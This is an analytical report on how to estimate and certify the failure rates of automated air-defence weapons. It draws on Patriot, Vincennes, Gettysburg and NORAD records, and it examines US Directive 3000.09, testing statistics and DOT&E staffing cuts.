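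However, verbal grades are hard to check. The FAA gives each of its terms a numerical range. A "remote" failure, for example, happens between about once in 100,000 and once in 10 million flight hours. Without such a scale, one reader may take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in 100,000. A wide numerical range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 100, would show the uncertainty and still let a decision-maker compare the risk with a limit.

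## What do the records of systems used in war show?

Armed forces have already used some automated air defences in war and have kept missile-warning systems on alert for decades. The records of these systems come from real conditions, unlike the evidence from tests and safety arguments. But calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times the system could have failed, and armed forces seldom publish both.

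### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that works much like the invented battery. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units for the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, studied their performance for ten months. The full report is classified, but the board published a short summary.

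The Patriots' task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. This is a good result from a small sample. If all nine count as successes, the calculation used for the battery's clean tests shows that the record is compatible with missing up to 28% of such missiles.

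The Patriots also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The aircraft were an American and a British fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriots had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third friendly-fire incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

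The task force found three main shortcomings:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, known as Mode IV, performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises too, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- The Patriots, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.
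- The Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and its operators had learned in training to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The published summary doesn't say whether an operator approved either of the two mistaken shots. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

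### One record, several failure rates

The Patriots made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so about 18% were mistaken. This count excludes a third friendly-fire incident, in which the Patriot was the target. With so few engagements, the 95% interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from 2% to 52%.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and dividing by that number gives a far lower rate. The task force also noted that 60 fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had tracked every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings.

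| Mistaken engagements per | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement (2 of 11) | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Coalition sortie (2 in 41,000) | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Sighting (2 in 2.46 million) | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

All three rates describe the same two mistakes, but they are useful for different purposes. A pilot cares about the rate per sortie, and one in 20,500 may seem tolerable beside the other dangers of war. A commander deciding whether to let Patriots fire without a human check also needs to know how often a decision to fire is wrong, and nearly one in five is alarming. The rate per sighting is closest to the failure rate per demand used for the invented battery, but it is also the least certain, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each unit tracked.

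The rate per engagement also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and still made two mistakes, only about 2% of engagements would have been mistaken, even though the Patriots would have been no safer for friendly pilots. This is the weakness of precision described earlier, and it makes the 18% a poor guide to any war with a different mix of aircraft and missiles.

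Even the count of 11 may be incomplete. The task force heard a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that crews fired at least 15 volleys. Several volleys may have been fired at the same target, but if all 15 were separate engagements, 13% of them would have been mistaken.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed a problem this rare. If each sortie counts as one track, a system with the Patriots' rate per sortie would have an 86% chance of passing the battery's 3,000 tests without a mistake. A campaign of the same size would also have too few sorties to confirm a repair. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired Patriot made mistakes less often than once in 20,500 sorties, its owners would need 61,500 sorties without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as in the whole campaign.

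### Vincennes: a human decision in seven minutes

The problem remains when a person makes the decision. The crew of the cruiser Vincennes made the decision themselves when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed the data, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. His comments accompany the Navy's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988).

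The crew decided to fire about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner. Early on, an operator received a single identification signal of a type that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left, because the operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. Some of them seem to have interpreted later information to fit that label, which would explain one man's mistaken report that the aircraft was descending.

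The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on the display in front of him, but he trusted the report. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain was also fighting gunboats, and he made his final decision in less than a minute.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision by itself. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Their disagreement affects how the case can be used to estimate a failure rate. A clearer display might prevent most similar accidents if the misreading was decisive, but it would make little difference if the captain would have fired anyway.

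### Gettysburg: a fault across the fleet

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. It fired two missiles at two US F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

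The captain decided to fire while relying on automated systems that were not working properly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed intermittently, and the crew members on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also gone down repeatedly, and the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

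Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group. They had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days.

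A Navy official told reporters that the identification fault was in software used across the fleet, not just on cruisers. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, so a common-cause failure could have affected many of them. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis.

Even the number of failures that night depends on what counts as a failure. The Navy lost one aircraft, fired on two and targeted three. By the definition of an unintended engagement used here, the count is two. Calculating a useful failure rate would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft the ships tracked and left alone. The investigation includes a chart showing that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but that figure can't be used as the denominator because it counts enemy attacks.

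The Patriot task force wanted more human control, yet people decided to fire in both naval cases. These cases show that an operator is a weak safeguard when the operator and the software depend on the same identification signals. The invented battery's operator would have this problem whenever the enemy jammed those signals. The cases don't show that human control is useless, because nobody publishes how often a crew stops a mistaken engagement.

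### Missile-warning alarms, 1979 and 1980

The US missile-warning system left an unusually detailed record. Satellites look for the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles in flight, and a command centre called NORAD combines the data. In 1979 and 1980 computers processed and transmitted the warnings, but people judged them at every stage, and only people could order a response.

After two false alarms in June 1980, two senators investigated. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published the number of conferences that officers had called to assess signals:

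| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore assessed a possible threat about every four days. The four threat assessments had different causes. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. The following month, somebody accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, producing signs of a massive attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be on an unusual course. On 3 June a faulty chip produced false reports of missiles.

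The chip was in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. But officers saw that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the numbers made no sense, and that different command posts were receiving different numbers. Within minutes they concluded that the warning was false. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault set off another alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

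Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, these officers had a separate source of data that the fault did not affect. The Air Force has since made this check more formal. It instructed the duty officer at the bomber command that, under most conditions, he or she should compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because starting engines is a premature reaction but is far from launching a weapon. GAO traced the false warnings to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and said the eventual fixes cost over $16 million. GAO's earlier report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, also blamed poor management for NORAD's inadequate computers.

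The record is much better for estimating how often alarms occur than how often they might lead to disaster. None of the 147 possible threats reached a missile attack conference, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% per threat. But if we count only the four more serious cases, the upper bound is 53%. Neither figure is reliable, because the cases were so different. For example, officers called the conference on 3 June partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

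The record also contains no missed warnings, since nobody attacked. Hart and Goldwater noted that there was confusion after officers had identified the June data as false. They asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that followed such errors, which the conference counts can't show.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

There is less evidence from the latest war. On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, reported that all six crew members survived and that the cause was under investigation. It did not identify the weapon or explain how automated the decision to fire was.

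The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets among 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war, but doesn't give the cause of the mistake or the number of sorties. A US F-16 was also lost to friendly fire on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary investigation found that another US aircraft had targeted it, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), so this loss doesn't belong in a count of mistakes by air defences on the ground or at sea.

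The losses of the three F-15Es might count as three failures or one. If they came from independent mistakes, the highest failure rate compatible with the record would be about 14 times the lowest, whatever the number of sorties. If one error caused all three, the highest rate would be about 220 times the lowest. Outsiders cannot tell which calculation applies until investigators publish the cause.

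### What the records leave out

Armed forces investigate accidents far more thoroughly than uneventful decisions, so a reader who sees only accident reports may think that a system fails more often than it does. Unreported near misses have the opposite effect. A crew that targets a friendly aircraft, notices the mistake and holds fire may never report it. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted is recorded in an investigation of a jet that the ship destroyed. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought that the computers produced such data two or three times a year.

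Some of the best evidence is secret. The Navy heavily redacted the Gettysburg investigation before publishing it and withheld the names of those it disciplined. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since an enemy could exploit a description of how a ship confuses friendly jets with missiles. But outsiders can't check whether the redacted material would raise or lower their estimate of the failure rate.

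Early accounts can also be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft in the Vincennes accident was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The inquiry could correct his account because the ship had recorded its sensor data. Without that data, the record might have described the accident as a reasonable response to a diving aircraft.

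### Learning the rate in service

The battery's owners could collect a better record from the start. In shadow operation, the battery would run during the campaign with its missiles locked, while a crew defended the area with other weapons. The software would log every track on which it would have fired. Shadow operation would supply the missing denominator, and the software's mistakes would kill no one. If the battery classified all 10,000 non-hostile tracks correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would be about one in 3,300.

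But the enemy has less reason to jam or deceive a battery that never fires, and the trial would also lack debris from the battery's own interceptions. Someone has to establish afterwards which tracks were hostile, and this may be hardest for the aircraft that confuse the software. The area also goes without the battery's protection until the trial ends.

Another option is to release the battery in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning using airliners. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, but flight tests before certification might provide evidence from only about 1,000. At the start, regulators need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than for the aircraft's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six,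 when the fleet is larger.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed this idea mathematically for driverless cars and called it confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the method as using conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. Safe operation then raises the bound for the next period.

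The battery shows why a short period helps. Take again the assessor who is 90% confident that the battery wrongly fires on no more than one track in 10,000, and who assumes the worst about everything else:

| Next non-hostile tracks | Guaranteed chance of no unintended engagement, before the tests | After 3,000 clean tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 87% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 35% |

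The tests barely improve the guarantee for a whole campaign, but they reduce the worst-case risk in the first 300 tracks from 13% to 3%. A commander could accept that risk and recalculate it after those 300 tracks.

Dividing the campaign into stages lets the commander stop after the first mistake, but it does not make the battery itself safer. An observer who began with no idea of the failure rate would give the battery a 91% chance of getting through the first 300 tracks without a mistake and a 23% chance of getting through all 10,000. Smaller stages leave the 23% unchanged, because the chances for the separate stages still multiply to 23%. This observer would expect about 3.3 unintended engagements if the whole campaign ran without stopping, whereas stopping immediately after the first would limit the number to one.

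Stopping immediately may be difficult. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Several batteries with the same fault could also fire before anyone understood what was happening.

War also weakens the main assumption behind bootstrapping, that the next stage resembles the last. A cautious commander would probably begin in a quiet area and move the battery somewhere more dangerous once it had a clean record, so that record would come from easier conditions than the battery would then face.

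### When an update or a countermeasure voids the record

Suppose the battery completes its first campaign without a mistake. With the original tests, it now has 13,000 clean tracks. How many of them count towards the next campaign, again with 10,000 non-hostile tracks, depends on what has changed:

| Change before the next campaign | Clean tracks that still count | Unintended engagements at the upper bound |
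| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13,000 | 2.3 |
| New software, which classifies all 13,000 recorded tracks correctly in a replay | 13,000 at best | 2.3 at best |
| New software, tested on only 300 tracks | 300 | 100 |
| A new kind of enemy interference on half of the tracks | None for the affected tracks | No limit below 5,000 |

Replaying recordings is a cheap way to recover much of the evidence after a software update, if the battery has stored the raw sensor data and the radar has not changed. It works less well if the new software would have pointed the radar elsewhere or ordered another scan, because the recording contains only the data that the old software collected.

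Frequent updates limit how much evidence can build up for any one version. A battery that meets 100 non-hostile tracks a day and receives new software every month gets only about 3,000 tracks per version, so the upper bound on its failure rate from service alone never falls below one in 1,000. A fleet of 100 batteries could lower the bound to one in 100,000 in the same month, but only for the conditions the fleet met. Refusing to update would preserve the record but leave known faults in place. The Navy was right to repair the identification software after the Gettysburg accident, even though the repaired version had to start a new record.

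Assessors can sometimes reuse some of the evidence from before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that treats safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does something similar for a driverless car moved to a new setting. In its example, adverse situations make up 9% of the new setting and 14% of the old one, which supports 90% confidence that the new setting is no harder. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, an assessor who began with 80% confidence in the car's safety has at least 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%, but further old evidence adds very little.

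A company that chooses an easier route for its cars can reasonably assume that the new setting is no harder than the old one. That assumption is much less justified after an enemy introduces a countermeasure, as with the jamming of Excalibur shells, because the enemy intended it to make conditions worse. The battery's owners would then have to rely mainly on tracks recorded since the countermeasure appeared, and at first they would have very few.

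## What does US Directive 3000.09 require, and does it yield a failure rate?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It sets out how the armed forces must test these weapons and who must approve them, but it gives no figure for how often one may fail. A commander could therefore have test results, simulations and service records for the battery and still not know how good that evidence needs to be.

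### Which version is in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the update lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a new working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

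On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the department to finish it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

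The directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities, and it covers only weapons, not unarmed platforms or other autonomous systems. A missile-warning system like NORAD's therefore falls outside it, although a false alarm could do far more harm than one mistaken shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software combining sensor data and selecting targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter if the battery's language model ran on a separate computer and only sent recommendations to crews.

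### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version said that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that autonomous weapons worked as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, which no finite number of tests can do. The 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but its section on testing still says the purpose is to "ensure" that weapons work.

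The new wording is more honest, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. It also lets testers leave out countermeasures that no real opponent could carry out, which makes the task more manageable. But somebody has to decide before the war which countermeasures are practicable. A British radar tester in 1942 who had not been told about Window could easily have left it out.

The directive sets a stricter standard by defining failure broadly enough to include the effects of enemy jamming and decoys. The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already included them. The 2023 version adds the aim of reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but doesn't define those levels.

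### Testing before and after fielding

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive contains the testing rules. They apply however the armed forces buy the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it:

- The hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and validation, including repeated cyber tests.
- The complete system must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must also analyse behaviour that nobody anticipated.
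- If the weapon uses AI, the tests must show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.
- After the first operational test, the owners must collect data from the system and test any further changes.

The rules on changes refer to the system's operating state, meaning what it is doing at a given moment. The battery might have states for searching, tracking, holding fire and firing. Suppose an update adds a state for jammed conditions, in which the battery ignores identification signals and classifies aircraft by speed and route. The engineers would first have to check that the update had not damaged critical safety features, such as the operator's ability to stop an engagement. They would then test the new state to the extent DOT&E directed. Because the battery could now go from tracking to firing by a new path, it might also need another operational test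 of the whole system.

This sensibly concentrates effort on the parts that have changed, but it fits conventional software better than a neural network. Retraining the battery's network could change how it classifies thousands of aircraft without adding any operating states.

Under the directive, the owners must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. A new enemy jammer, for example, can make an old test record obsolete, so even an unchanged battery may have to go back to the range. But the directive sets no minimum number of tests after a change and no time limit for reprogramming, which only has to be "sufficiently" rapid. A force under attack will want new software within days, while testers may need weeks to collect a useful number of clean tracks.

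### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
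| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Controls, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Preventing failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability under those conditions |
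| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The directive requires that tests before fielding assess the weapon's reliability in a way consistent with the harm that an unintended engagement could do. A good test programme would meet this requirement even if it found that the battery fired on one friendly aircraft in 50. The three officials would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable, and the directive contains no figure to compare it with.

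An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Here too, the officials have to judge whether a change is large enough to require new reviews.

Weapons exempt from the reviews include semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defences. The exemption for supervised defences covers the local defence of bases, ships and other platforms with people on board against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.

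The invented battery might qualify for the exemption. It fits the description well if it protects a base against missiles and its operator can stop an engagement. If it guards a wide area that airliners cross, its role is harder to call local defence. Crewed aircraft are also hard to classify, because they are equipment with people inside. If a commander disabled the operator's ability to intervene, the battery would lose the exemption and need senior approval.

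Exempt weapons must still go through all the testing, but three of the department's most senior officials do not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the weapons are fielded. There are good reasons for the exemption, since these weapons protect people who may have only seconds to react, and forces have used some of them for decades. But Patriot batteries and Aegis ships, which are the kind of defence the exemption describes, have carried out some of the best-documented unintended engagements.

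In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for other weapons too. The waiver does not cover the testing rules in Section 3. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notification when the department grants a waiver.

### Where a number could come from

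The directive provides for numerical limits. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The department doesn't appear to have published any general threshold.

The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of failure, but it doesn't require each programme to state its own maximum failure rate and the evidence for it. It could have done so without setting a single figure for all weapons, which would make little sense because some could do far more harm than others.

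The directive also cites Military Standard 882E, the department's general standard for system safety, which does contain numbers. An appendix to the standard gives an example scale for the probability of an accident over an item's lifetime. An accident is "frequent" if the probability is at least one in ten, and "improbable" if it is below one in a million.

Suppose the battery's lifetime consists of one campaign with 10,000 non-hostile tracks. To count as "improbable", an unintended engagement would need a probability of no more than about one in 10 billion per track. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion tests without an unintended engagement. With its 3,000 tracks, the team can't even rule out "frequent". A frequent accident that could kill people falls into the standard's highest risk class, and a senior acquisition official would have to accept that risk before anyone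 used the battery.

The standard warns that the probability of failure of a software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. It therefore prescribes how thoroughly engineers must work on software based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The battery would fall into the most demanding category, so its engineers would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. This work should prevent many failures, but completing it does not give the engineers a failure rate.

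"Sufficient confidence" also has no numerical value. If we read it as statistical confidence, the same clean tests support very different claims about the campaign:

| Confidence level | Unintended engagements at the upper bound, with jamming as rare as in the tests | With half of the tracks jammed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.3 | 114 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 261 |
| 95% | 10 | 475 |
| 99% | 15 | 712 |

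An official who accepted 80% confidence could report roughly half as many possible unintended engagements as one who insisted on 95%, given the same battery and tests. The assumption about jamming makes a much larger difference, so a confidence level is of little use unless the official also states which enemy they assumed.

### From the directive to a test plan

Lower-level guidance is more detailed than the directive. The department's Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and calls for precision, recall and representative test data. Guidebooks from 2025 cover the earlier developmental tests, and the one on autonomous systems lists conditions for testers to consider.

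Neither the manual nor that guidebook sets a failure rate or a confidence level for every system. The expectation that testers will state their confidence comes from broader practice. In 2010 DOT&E asked for operational test plans based on designed experiments to include statistical confidence and power. Power is the chance that a test will reveal a problem of a given size. Defence testers often use 80% confidence, which is less strict than the 95% used for the battery so far.

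The battery's test record looks much weaker when we apply this guidance:

1. All 3,000 tracks were non-hostile, so the team can't calculate recall or precision. It needs tracks of attackers as well.
2. The tracks do not represent the expected campaign. Only 1% were jammed, and if the enemy jams half of the tracks in the campaign, the two mixes overlap by just 51%.
3. The power is low where it matters most. If the battery wrongly fired on 2% of jammed tracks, it would make 100 unintended engagements in such a campaign, but 30 jammed test tracks would reveal the problem only 45% of the time. With 150 jammed tracks, the chance would be 95%.

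To finish the plan, someone has to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable. Suppose that the enemy jams half of the tracks and that the battery makes mistakes only on those. The number of clean jammed tracks the team needs is then:

| Acceptable unintended engagements in the campaign | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | About 800 | About 1,500 |
| 1 | About 8,000 | About 15,000 |
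| 0.1 | About 80,000 | About 150,000 |

A normal test programme could cover the first row, but the last would probably require simulation. The guidance helps the team set up this calculation, but people have to supply the limit on unintended engagements, the confidence level and the forecast of jamming. These inputs determine whether the team needs hundreds of tests or more than 100,000.

### Fewer people to check the tests

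The directive relies heavily on DOT&E, which must evaluate whether testing of the weapons it oversees justifies sufficient confidence, set standards for collecting data after fielding, and decide how much retesting a change needs. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results and published the office's authorised civilian positions by area:

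| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of positions before the cuts is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126, of which 106 were filled. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) also gives 126, citing GAO's review. All three sources give 30 as the number remaining afterwards.

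The number of weapon programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, and GAO found that several factors contributed. The workload per person still grew, from about three programmes for each authorised civilian position before the cuts, using the lower starting figure, to almost six just after them. If the list has stayed the same length, the partial recovery in staffing by January 2026 brought this down to about four. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors.

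Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. According to Breaking Defense, electronic warfare was one of the areas where expertise had become thin, and testers would need that expertise to judge whether the battery's jamming trials were realistic. The staff have a stake in the matter, because their office had just lost most of its civilian positions, but they also know the work best.

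GAO found that the cuts also streamlined some processes, and the office gained a technical director and a team for space and strategic warfare. GAO has not shown that a weapon failed in use because of the cuts, and it would be too early to expect such evidence.

A growing share of weapons may escape DOT&E's oversight. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of middle-tier programmes, but that in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Some DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Section 3 of the directive would still apply to an autonomous weapon bought this way, but DOT&E approves test plans only for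 major programmes and those on its list. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon would largely be checking its own tests.

The department has also fallen behind on its plans for responsible AI. The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and uses that strategy's definition of "robust AI". According to a GAO report of October 2026, described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the office in charge of the strategy had filled three of its ten positions by February, and 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. The count does not show how many of the 29 efforts matter for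 weapons testing.

### The case for faster fielding

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines robustness as maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, a demanding standard for a weapon facing an inventive enemy, but like the directive, it gives no numbers.

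Air defence is under some of the greatest pressure. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month, Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed up approval of weapons that can destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which it wants to have working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

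There is also a technical argument for fielding these systems quickly. If the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, fielding a few batteries early, with tight limits, would provide more relevant data than a long test programme. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that any policy on this technology would be outdated after six months and had to take account of what adversaries were doing.

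Better testing could also save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test repeatedly in small steps, collect user feedback throughout, and use digital twins (detailed computer models of the product). GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Pentagon plans to revise its main testing policies by the end of 2026.

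GAO noted that weapons programmes have attributed delays partly to problems found during testing. This is weak evidence against testing, because the faults would have existed anyway. Skipping tests would not make an air-defence battery that confuses friendly jets with missiles ready any sooner.

### The case against a rushed revision

Gallego (2026), a letter from the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego to Hegseth, argues that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. It adds that allies who suffer such an accident might restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Ordinary reliability analysis would miss this incentive. If the letter is right, an enemy might jam the battery's identification signals even when it has no attack to hide, hoping the battery will shoot down an ally's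 airliner.

Gallego asked the department to answer six questions by 26 June, including how it would prevent friendly fire and whether it had assessed this kind of manipulation. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him about a week after he sent the letter.

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could satisfy by deciding where and when to switch the battery on. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions and that the directive maintains this. People who rely on that statement may expect a human to check each shot, which the directive does not require.

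Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about a revision. He told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case. But wanting a reliable weapon is not always enough to get one. Commanders don't want to shoot down their own aircraft, yet the Patriot's identification system had performed badly in many exercises before 2003 and nobody had fixed it.

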